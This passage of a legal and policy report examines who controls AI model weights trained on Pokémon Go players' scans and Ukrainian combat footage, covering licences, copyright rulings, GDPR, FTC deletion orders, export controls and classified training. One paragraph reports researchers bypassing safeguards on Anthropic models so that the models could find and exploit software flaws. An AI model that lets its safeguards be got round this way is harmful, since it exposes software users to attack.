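- transferable, so Niantic could hand the licence itself to another company
- sublicensable, so Niantic could keep the licence and also let other companies use the scans.

WIPO's *Pokémon Go* quotes nearly the same sentence, without the word "perpetual", from the terms of Niantic's earlier game Ingress, so players who scanned in 2020 and 2021 very probably accepted much the same wording. This licence would have let Niantic give Vantor the videos themselves without asking anyone, and keeping them out of the agreement was a business decision.

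The main limit in the licence was that Niantic had to use the uploads "in connection with operating and providing the Services and Content". But the terms defined the services as any Niantic product, and they added a right to make "any new product or service" from the uploads, with changes by "any outside party of its choice". They mentioned neither AI training nor military use. A player might argue that the licence doesn't cover helping soldiers to navigate, since European courts read unclear consumer terms in the consumer's favour, though "any new product" is broad rather than unclear.

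The wording changed when the company split in May 2025. Niantic (2025) added a separate licence for AR scans. *Niantic to Niantic Spatial ToS changes*, a user-made comparison on Diffchecker, shows what the new company added to the old terms. Niantic Spatial (2026) has since rewritten the terms.

| Terms | Whose products the uploads may serve | AI training named? |
|---|---|---|
| Niantic, 9 May (probably 2023) | Niantic's | No |
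| Niantic, 29 May 2025, for AR scans | Niantic's, and those of any company to which it passes the licence or a sublicence | No |
| Niantic Spatial, 30 May 2025 | Niantic Spatial's | Yes |
| Niantic Spatial, 20 February 2026 | Niantic Spatial's and its affiliates' | Yes, including "semantic and geospatial models" |

The later terms probably do not cover older scans. Someone who stopped playing in 2023 never accepted them, and the company told Kotaku that the scans fell under the terms that applied "at the time". The company may not have needed the new wording, since the old licence was already transferable and did not forbid training.

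Niantic described a narrower purpose to players than the licence allowed. In *Scanning a PokéStop*, it said the recordings would help it make 3-D maps and "deliver new types of AR experiences". That difference matters little in contract law, but under privacy law it matters what people understood when they agreed.

### Licences that name the model

Suppose a licence forbids the recipient to pass "the data" to anyone else. The recipient trains a model on the data and sends the weights to another company. On a plain reading, this doesn't breach the licence, because the recipient shared only the weights. The data holder might reply that the model is a "derivative work", which many licences also restrict. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019) considers it highly uncertain that weights would count as one.

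They found "non-commercial" just as unclear. A company that trains a model on non-commercial data for a charity may later want to reuse it for other purposes, such as offering a demining charity's mine detector to an army. The usual licences don't make clear whether the ban on commercial use applies to the project, the company or the weights.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore wrote the Montreal Data License, a set of standard terms that defines a model and the act of training one. A data holder can use it to grant some rights and refuse others, for example allowing in-house use of a trained model but not the sale of its outputs or of the model itself. The licence has no effect until a data holder adopts it, and its main categories separate research from commercial use, not civilian from military use. It defines training as exposing an "Untrained Model" to the data, which fits training from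 scratch better than fine-tuning, now the usual way to adapt a model.

A data holder who wants to prevent military use needs a field-of-use restriction, a licence term that limits what the licensee may use the material for. The best-known examples apply to models rather than data. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for U.S. government agencies and their defence contractors, so a licensor can waive such a restriction when it chooses. On paper, a restriction can also cover models derived from the original. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to attach the same restrictions. It counts as a derivative any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs, including by distillation.

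Niantic Spatial protects its own technology with terms of this kind. Users may not use its services "or any Output" to develop a competing product, which would cover distillation. Under its business terms, customers get a revocable licence to its software kit that they cannot transfer or sublicense. The licence that players gave Niantic had none of these limits.

The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) has gone furthest in treating weights like the data they were trained on. It lets approved researchers use human genetic data that is too sensitive to publish, but they may not pass on the data or its "Data Derivatives". NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on this data, including their parameters, as Data Derivatives. Researchers may still train these models if NIH approves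 the use. They may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep the weights after the project closes.

If a rule like this applied to Avengers Labs, a British company could share a detector only with other admitted partners and would have to delete the weights when its access agreement ended. A drone maker would struggle to accept those terms. The NIH rule would also need different wording, because it covers generative models, and a target detector that returns boxes and labels isn't generative.

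NIH describes the ban on sharing and keeping these models as a temporary pause while it works out how to protect the data. In December 2025, it asked for comments on a draft policy setting common rules for all its controlled-access data (NIH, 2025). NIH is concerned that a model may leak somebody's genome, so a future rule might exempt models that pass a leak test.

### Recipients who never signed

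A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ukraine licenses its footage to company A on condition that no derived model goes to a third country. Company A sells the weights to company B, which sells them to company C. Ukraine can sue A for breach of contract, but it has no contract with B or C. It could require A to make every buyer sign the same terms, but if A doesn't, Ukraine can again only sue A, which may have no money left by then. Someone who finds the weights on a public website or in a crashed drone hasn't agreed to any contract.

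In English law, a company that knowingly persuades another to break a contract can be liable, so Ukraine might still have a claim against B if B knew about the condition. Trade secret law can go further. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a court can act against goods whose design or functioning "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A detector might qualify even if it contains none of the original frames. But the claimant must have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret, and must show that someone misused it and that the seller knew or should have known. A company that trained its model with permission and broke only a resale clause may not have misused the secret.

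### Is there a copy in the weights?

Copyright binds people who never signed a licence, so it would bind anyone who later received the weights if the weights contained a copy of the protected work. In November 2025, a German and an English court ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain such a copy.

In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics when users asked for them. The Munich Regional Court decided on 11 November that memorised lyrics inside the model were themselves a reproduction, and that ChatGPT made another when it delivered them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the judges found it irrelevant that the model stores a work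 as probability values rather than as a plain copy. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to find whole books in Llama.

OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The Munich Regional Court held that the exception covers assembling training data, but not keeping lyrics in the finished model, because storing them serves no further analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The judges recognised that a developer can't easily remove training data from a model, but left that problem to the developer, which might filter outputs, buy a licence or retrain (Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of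 the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). Its remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model, into the country. On 4 November the judge, Joanna Smith, found that the weights store none of Getty's pictures and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). She said it was "of no relevance" that Stability's training had involved copying the pictures (Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). Niantic Spatial similarly described its own models to Kotaku as "the product of that training".

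The rulings differ partly because the facts did. ChatGPT output the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion had never stored or reproduced the pictures. A model can hold one book in full and almost nothing of another, as Llama did with *1984* and *Sandman Slim*, so both courts could be right about the works before them. The courts also applied different laws. The Munich court had to decide whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics, while the London court had to decide whether the model was an infringing copy under British statute.

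Neither ruling was final in 2026.

| Case | Ruling | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | Memorised lyrics in the model are a reproduction | Appeal before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, still undecided at the end of July 2026 |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich | Same finding for six songs in a music generator, July 2026 | Not final; Suno was considering an appeal |
| Getty v Stability AI, London | The weights are not an infringing copy | Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 |

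Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* and the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) report the status of the OpenAI case. The same presiding judge heard both German cases, so the Suno ruling doesn't independently confirm her view. But the ruling is new in covering training done abroad. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the court decided that it could judge Suno's training in the United States, partly because of a special rule for collecting societies such as GEMA. A data holder that isn't a collecting society could not count on the same result.

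Getty argues on appeal that a thing can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cover the appeal. If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful to import into Britain because of how it was trained abroad, regardless of what it had memorised. Such a ruling would be very useful to data holders, because as the law stood after the trial, a company could train on unlicensed pictures in a country that tolerates it and sell the weights in Britain, provided that the weights stored none of the pictures.

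The EU's Court of Justice will also rule on chatbots that repeat news articles. An adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models give infringing answers, as reported in Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such advice but don't have to.

Even a complete victory for GEMA would do little against military use. Copyright protects expression, such as the words of a song or the composition of a photograph, but not skills or facts, such as the position of a doorway or the shape of a tank with a cage welded on top. OpenAI could comply with the Munich order by filtering out the lyrics, and ChatGPT would write as well as before. Merullo and colleagues deleted most of a model's memorised text without harming its reasoning. A partner that removed every stored frame from a detector would satisfy the Munich judges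 and could continue using the detector.

Some of the raw data may have little copyright protection, because copyright usually requires creative choices by a human author, and a drone camera that records continuously involves few of them. Where a licence allowed the copying, as the players' licence very probably did, there is no infringement.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to model weights only if they contain such information. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model as such stores no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, whose members include the national regulators, rejected this as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

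Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data directly from the model or to get it in answers to queries, even by accident. The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer needs to document why its model qualifies, for example with the results of attacks on it.

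The result for Niantic's models depends on the place scanned. Each scan included the time, the location and the movements of the player's phone, so it was very probably personal data at upload, although Niantic blurred faces and number plates afterwards. A map trained on hundreds of scans of a fountain retains little about any one player. A map of the inside of a flat can reveal more, because Nasypanyi and colleagues' attack recovers a room's layout from such weights, and a positioning map has to record where the room is. Anyone with the map and an address book could find out who lives there. Such a map would probably fail the Board's test, while a global model trained on millions of places might pass.

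If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, so the people in the training data have no privacy claim against its sale to an army. The Board accepts this even where the developer broke the law during training, as long as the model was actually made anonymous afterwards. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it must have its own legal basis and should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If a regulator has publicly ruled against the developer, the company would find it hard to claim ignorance.

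### Consent to a game

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must usually show that this purpose is compatible with the original one. It has to consider the link between the two purposes, the setting in which people gave the data and the possible consequences for them. According to DroneXL, Iris Muis, a data ethics expert at Utrecht University, told Trouw that people can't picture how somebody might use their data in five years. A player who agreed to help with AR experiences seems a good example of this. Companies can rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but the European Data Protection Board then asks regulators to consider what uses of their data people could reasonably have expected.

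The timing helps the company, however. Suppose Niantic trained an anonymous positioning model in 2023 to place Pokémon accurately on a street, and its successor, Niantic Spatial, offered the model to a defence partner in 2025. The training used personal data for roughly the purpose Niantic had announced. The offer gave the model a new purpose but used no personal data, so the rule against changing purposes may not apply, even though this is the change that upsets players. The rule would apply again if Niantic Spatial trained a new model for military customers on stored scans that were still personal data.

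If a contributor withdraws consent, the company must stop using his scan, but the withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, and the GDPR doesn't require the company to retrain an anonymous model.

Privacy law makes exceptions for defence. The GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security, or to member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Danish forces that train a detector on combat footage would therefore largely fall under national rules. The exclusion is meant for states, so a games company that collects scans from Europeans isn't exempt just because an army later becomes a customer. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a wider exemption, which lets an organisation set aside many of its duties when required for "defence purposes", and a British contractor might be able to invoke it.

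In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would count as personal only for an organisation that could itself reasonably identify the person. The proposal would also make it easier for companies to cite a legitimate interest when they train AI. The first change would matter more here, because a recipient could argue that weights contain no personal data in its hands, even if the developer could still connect them to a player.

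### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes take action against the model itself. The clearest precedent is a U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against a company that never shared its raw data. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's complaint, between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it sold to business customers. The customers did not receive the users' photos. NBC News reported in 2019 that Everalbum was also offering the technology to the military. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived its users by telling them that face recognition would be off unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. It also alleged that the company had promised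 to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

The FTC's final order, in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial measurements it had taken without consent, and every model and algorithm it had developed wholly or partly with users' data. The company therefore could not keep a model by arguing that it had also been trained on the public datasets. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, contrasted the order with earlier settlements that had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

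In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The settlement therefore partly reaches those third parties, but an instruction from Rite Aid is weaker than an order against them.

The agency has since become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after the White House called for a review of orders that burden AI innovation. The Rytr order did not require the company to delete a model, so withdrawing it does not overturn the Everalbum precedent. According to Opinion 28/2024, European regulators can also order a company to erase the unlawfully used data, the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate.

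Pokémon Go players would have a harder case than Ever's users. Niantic asked them to opt in and told them that it was making 3-D maps. It didn't tell them about military customers, but it doesn't seem to have promised not to have any. An order to Niantic Spatial also would not by itself remove weights from a Vantor device. A ministry or company that licenses its data can protect itself better than the players could by writing limits on use into the licence beforehand.

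### Clauses to bar military use

Suppose a city lets a mapping company film its streets but doesn't want models trained on the videos to help armed forces. A ban on sharing the videos would not be enough. The city would need roughly the following clauses, but a company with defence customers might well refuse them and film another city.

| Clause | What the company agrees to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
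| Derived models | The terms cover any weights trained wholly or partly on the videos, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on another covered model's outputs | After a few generations of models, nobody may be able to show the connection |
| Field of use | No use by or for armed forces, or in weapons, targeting or military navigation | The same positioning software guides a delivery robot and a military one, and a civilian contractor may hide the final customer |
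| Passing on | No transfer of weights unless the new recipient signs the same terms directly with the city | Thieves and finders sign nothing, and published weights can't be recalled |
| Sale of the company | The city must approve any transfer of the licence or change of owner | The existing owners can take on defence work themselves |
| Records | The company logs which data and earlier models went into each new one, and lets an auditor check | Military customers may keep auditors out, and a false log is hard to detect from outside |
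| End of licence | The company deletes the videos and all covered weights, and certifies that it has done so | The city can't verify that no copy remains |
| Breach | A fixed sum for each breach, and a right to ask a court to stop the use | An army may value the model more than the fixed sum, and U.S. law limits copyright owners to compensation when the government or its authorised contractors use their work |

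## Do export controls and secrecy rules cover trained weights?

Unlike a contract, export control law still applies to an item after it changes hands. According to the regulations on eCFR, an arms export licence from the U.S. State Department covers only the items, uses and parties named in it, and a later owner needs new permission to pass the item to another country. Secrecy law likewise still applies to a classified file after someone passes it on. But lawmakers wrote both kinds of law for machines, blueprints and documents, and they don't fit weights well.

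### Two lists

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the weapons and other "defense articles" on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, including dual-use ones. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Companies don't need a licence to export an item without its own ECCN to most countries, unless the user or purpose is banned.

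Both sets of rules also control information. Under the ITAR, "technical data" includes what someone needs to design, build, operate or repair a defence article, and Stanford's *Export Controls Decision Tree* lists photographs and plans as examples. The definition also covers software directly related to weapons, and classified information about them. The EAR's equivalent term, "technology", means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Showing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside the United States also counts as an export.

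A drone that steers itself to a target needs a detector's weights to do so, but the weights don't tell anyone how to build the drone, as a blueprint would. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so its drafters did not have today's AI in mind.

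Officials could control weights based on the computing power used to train them, the data they were trained on, or their intended use. The United States has tried the first approach and has partial rules for the other two.

### Control by computing power

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for AI model weights. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Sending them to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would refuse licence applications by default, except for a list of allies, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

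The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave two reasons for controlling weights. The weights are hard to reproduce, whereas a model's design and code are often public or easy to reverse-engineer, and anyone who steals the weights can immediately copy them and send them anywhere. The rule put no new limits on using a model through its owner's server.

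The AI Diffusion Rule also covered derived models, which most data licences do not cover. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covers weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that fine-tuning or compressing those weights would not have freed them from control. The licence requirement would not have depended on the fine-tuning data, so a British company would have needed an American licence to export such a model whether it had fine-tuned it on combat footage or on recipes.

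A specialised military model would have escaped altogether. Suppose a detector needs 200 billion operations to process a frame, and training on a frame takes three times as many. Fifty passes through 5 million frames would then take

5,000,000 × 50 × 3 × 200,000,000,000 = 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is about 670,000 times below the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable guide to how capable a general-purpose model is, but it is a poor guide to whether a small model can find a tank.

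The control never operated in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due by 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge told enforcement staff not to apply it. But the announcement didn't repeal the rule, and 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it for themselves. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

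The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule tightened controls on the chips that train models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that such computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

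The new control starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could train the detector above in four or five days. Limits on chips may therefore slow a rival's training of its largest language models, but they hardly affect its ability to train such a detector if it already has the right footage.

### Control by training data

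A law could treat weights as controlled if the training data was controlled, much as the U.S. National Institutes of Health treats generative models trained on its genetic data. According to Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, the ITAR has no such automatic rule, and control depends on what the information reveals. A dataset may be technical data if it shows how well a weapon on the munitions list performs, records its targeting settings, or comes from simulations of controlled missions. Weights "may be" controlled if they reflect the characteristics or abilities of a controlled system.

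Suppose an arms manufacturer trains two models on the same controlled missile drawings. The first answers questions about the missile's dimensions, so its weights very probably contain technical data. The second only predicts how long a supplier will take to deliver a part, and its weights may reveal nothing about the missile. On Friling Law's reading, the first model would be controlled and the second might not be.

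Someone has to determine what the weights contain, and failing to extract a drawing doesn't prove it isn't there. A cautious company would therefore treat both models as controlled. It can also file a commodity jurisdiction request, which asks the State Department to decide which set of rules applies.

Much of Ukraine's archive of combat footage may fall outside the ITAR's definition of technical data, because an aerial picture of a Russian tank doesn't help anyone build or operate an American weapon. Footage from an American thermal camera could be more sensitive if it showed how far away the camera can detect a vehicle. The frames most useful for training may not be the ones that export law protects.

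### Control by intended use

End-use controls apply to an item because of what the buyer plans to do with it. Under section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for any item covered by the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. BIS can do this even if the item isn't on a control list, and regardless of how it was trained.

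The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation has a similar control. National authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation defines that term fairly narrowly, mainly as building the item into listed military equipment or using it to make such equipment. The definition would cover a navigation model that an embargoed country's army built into a missile, but might not cover the same model running on its soldiers' ordinary phones.

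Commerce made its boldest use of section 744.22 in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*).

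The order was a direct attempt to control capability. Commerce treated answering a foreigner's query over the internet as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence even if it shipped no weights abroad. That conflicts with BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

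Mayer Brown points to two other weaknesses. Technology has to be required for some other controlled item, and the letter did not name one. Section 744.22 also concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Lifting them did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them.

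If it did have that power, keeping a model on a server would no longer exempt its owner from export law. This could affect Ukraine's partners if they used an American company's hosted model to plan operations. A drone that carries model weights on board raises the older and simpler question of whether a controlled item has crossed a border.

### A street navigator and a tank detector

The three triggers give quite different results for a civilian navigation model, such as the one Niantic Spatial may supply to Vantor, than for a target detector trained on Ukrainian footage.

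| Reason for control | Navigation model trained on street scans | Target detector trained on an ally's footage |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | None now that 4E091 has gone, and the model was very probably far below its threshold | None, for the same reasons |
| Training data | Very unlikely, since scans of public streets reveal nothing about weapons | Possible, if the frames reveal how controlled equipment performs |
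| Intended use | Depends on the foreign buyer and on whether somebody adapts the model for a weapon | Very probably controlled, because its purpose is military |

Niantic Spatial and Vantor are both American companies, so if one gives weights to the other inside the United States, that isn't an export unless foreign employees get access. Export law therefore largely doesn't apply to the step that upset Pokémon Go players, in which a civilian model gained a military customer. It would matter if Vantor wanted to sell the finished system to a foreign army.

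Friling Law writes that the case for ITAR control grows stronger the more deeply an AI system is built into a weapon. If Vantor adapted Niantic Spatial's model specially for a military drone, the adapted weights could fall under the ITAR while the original stayed under the EAR and continued to guide delivery robots. The two sets of weights might contain nearly all the same information from the scans.

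Export controls on the detector depend more on what it is designed to do than on the footage used to train it. Friling Law thinks regulators are unlikely to treat software that identifies targets or guides weapons separately from the weapon itself. The EU's Common Military List, whose categories Britain's list largely shares, similarly includes target recognition equipment specially designed for military use and software specially designed to operate it. A detector trained entirely on staged photos of tanks would probably need the same licence as one trained on Ukraine's 5 million frames.

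A British company that trained a detector on Avengers Labs would probably need Ukraine's permission to take the weights out of Ukraine and Britain's permission to sell them to a Gulf state. These requirements partly make up for the lack of a resale clause in the company's contract with Ukraine. But British officials would decide on the sale under British policy, and they might approve one that Ukraine would have refused.

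Under the ITAR, American engineers who help foreigners design, improve or integrate a controlled targeting system can also be providing a "defense service", even if they send no files. An American who sat in a Ukrainian data room and advised the local team on training its detector might need approval for the advice alone. This rule controls know-how, which comes closer to controlling capability than a ban on copying records does.

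### Once the weights are public

Publishing weights usually takes them out of dual-use controls. BIS's 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, which BIS called its general practice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. This makes some sense, because refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can download something better.

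A company might need a licence to send a closed model to one military intelligence service but not to publish the model, which would make it available to every such service. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT, for example, could download Llama. However, BIS's exemption concerned large general models and may not cover weapons software. Friling Law warns that the ITAR's exception for public information is narrow and that publishing controlled material without permission may itself be a violation.

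A rule against publishing weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A court could treat the weights of a chatbot, which writes text, differently from those of a detector, which draws boxes around objects in a video.

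### Teaching a model secrets

Governments can also control data by classifying it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a copy of a model would go into a secure data centre approved for classified projects. The Defense Department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

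The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan that resembles Ukraine's platforms, except that the data is secret and the models are chatbots. Language models on classified networks had previously processed secret documents but had not been trained on them. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. A defence official expected training on classified data to make the models more accurate at some tasks.

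The main worry is about people inside the Defense Department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the whole department could reveal secrets to staff who aren't cleared for them. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments and admit people only to those they need. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," said Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst.

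Training a separate model for each combination of access would soon become impractical, since ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents when someone asks a question. One model can serve everybody because the software searches only the documents that the user may see. If an analyst loses her clearance, the agency can revoke her access to the documents without changing any weights.

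With retrieval, an agency keeps control of its records, but the model learns very little from them. A chatbot can use a manual to report how many warships are in the Gulf, but an image model needs training on many pictures to get better at spotting a half-hidden launcher. An agency that wants that skill therefore has to accept some of the risk of training. Removable modules, like those Roland and colleagues trained, could reduce that risk. Ten compartments would need ten modules rather than 1,023 models, one for each combination of compartments, and each user's copy would run only the modules that user is cleared for. The agency would first need strong evidence that nothing from one module had leaked into the rest of the model.

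### Classified weights and their owner

Weights trained on secrets would probably be classified too. The 2009 U.S. executive order on classification requires people who restate secret information, or generate it "in new form", to carry over the markings from the source. Weights that can reproduce a secret report surely contain it in a new form. The case is weaker for weights that have only learned to recognise a launcher, unless that ability reveals something secret, such as which features American analysts look for.

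In practice, a security officer can't easily sort the weights into these two kinds. The safe course is to give the whole file the highest classification of anything in its training data and restrict who may use it. This protects the records, but a detector trained on 5 million unclassified frames and 100 top-secret ones would then be off limits to most of the soldiers who could use it, and to most allies. An army that wants a detector on every drone therefore has a good reason to leave out the top-secret frames.

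Under the standard terms of U.S. defence contracts, a company generally keeps ownership of software it develops and the government gets a licence, so the Pentagon doesn't automatically own a model trained on its data. The breadth of that licence depends largely on who paid for the development. The terms were not designed around who supplied the training data, so a government that provides the data but not the money should explicitly negotiate its rights to the weights.

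Under classification rules, an AI company that owned a model trained on secret reports would still need the government's permission to take the weights out of the secure data centre, sell them or use the model's answers to train its public chatbot. Ukraine gives partners access to its frames under a contract and an export permit, which leave those partners much freer to use what their models have learned.

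## Who is responsible for a military use that the data's suppliers did not choose?

Licences, export permits and secrecy rules help determine who may hold a set of weights, but they don't settle who should answer to the people who supplied the data or the people an army uses the model against. Floris De Hingh, the Dutch player who scanned the inside of his flat, never imagined that his game could have military implications, according to NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026). He opposes the American war against Iran and worries about Vantor's work for the U.S. military.

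People usually count as responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, knew it would happen or could have foreseen it, and could have acted differently. Their gains also matter, because it seems fair that those who profit from a risk should bear more of its consequences.

### From the player to the army

| Party | What it knew or could foresee | What it could prevent | What it gained or stood to gain |
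|---|---|---|---|
| Players | That Niantic was making 3-D maps, but little about defence | Their own uploads, beforehand | In-game items |
| Niantic, the collector | By 2024, that armies might buy the model | Collecting scans without asking about defence | An archive that few competitors had |
| Niantic Spatial, the developer | That it was offering the model to defence customers | The deal, or particular uses through licence terms | Military customers |
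| Vantor, the contractor | Who its customers are and what they want | Adopting a model without knowing what went into it | The ground half of its positioning system |
| An armed force | The mission, the place and who lives there | Each particular use | Positioning that works under jamming |

A few people warned early on about military interest. In June 2020, three months before the wider release of scanning, Carter and Egliston (2020) pointed out in *Why Pokémon Go's plan to 3D-scan the world is dangerous* that augmented-reality companies were already selling to security agencies and the military. Their main fear was surveillance, and they did not predict drone navigation. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney gave Taylor an older example of civilian app data having military consequences, in which data from the fitness app Strava revealed the locations of military facilities.

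A player could easily have missed all this, but Niantic could not have, because Hanke's previous company had supplied maps to American troops. McClendon publicly discussed military buyers in November 2024, when Niantic was receiving about 1 million scans a week. If that pace held until Niantic sold its games business in late May 2025, it collected roughly 28 million more scans after his remarks.

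McClendon then became Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, so the new company can't claim it didn't know what the old one knew. In early 2026 its director of product management, Tory Smith, told a conference in London that the system shared with Vantor could serve drones, robots and "a soldier-borne device". According to Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026), the 70% drop in error mentioned earlier came from tests that combined both companies' software, and the baseline was apparently GPS's typical error of about 5 metres.

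### Consent to a game feature

Iris Muis, the data ethicist at Utrecht, also told Trouw that a later use of people's data may have effects they fundamentally disagree with. Consent is supposed to let people refuse uses they object to, which they can't do if nobody tells them about those uses. DroneXL concludes that consent to a game "is not consent for a weapons program", even if the weapons turn out to be defensible.

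This argument doesn't assume that military use is wrong. A player in Kharkiv might gladly have scanned more fountains to help the Ukrainian army, and De Hingh would probably have refused to help the American one, but neither of them got to decide.

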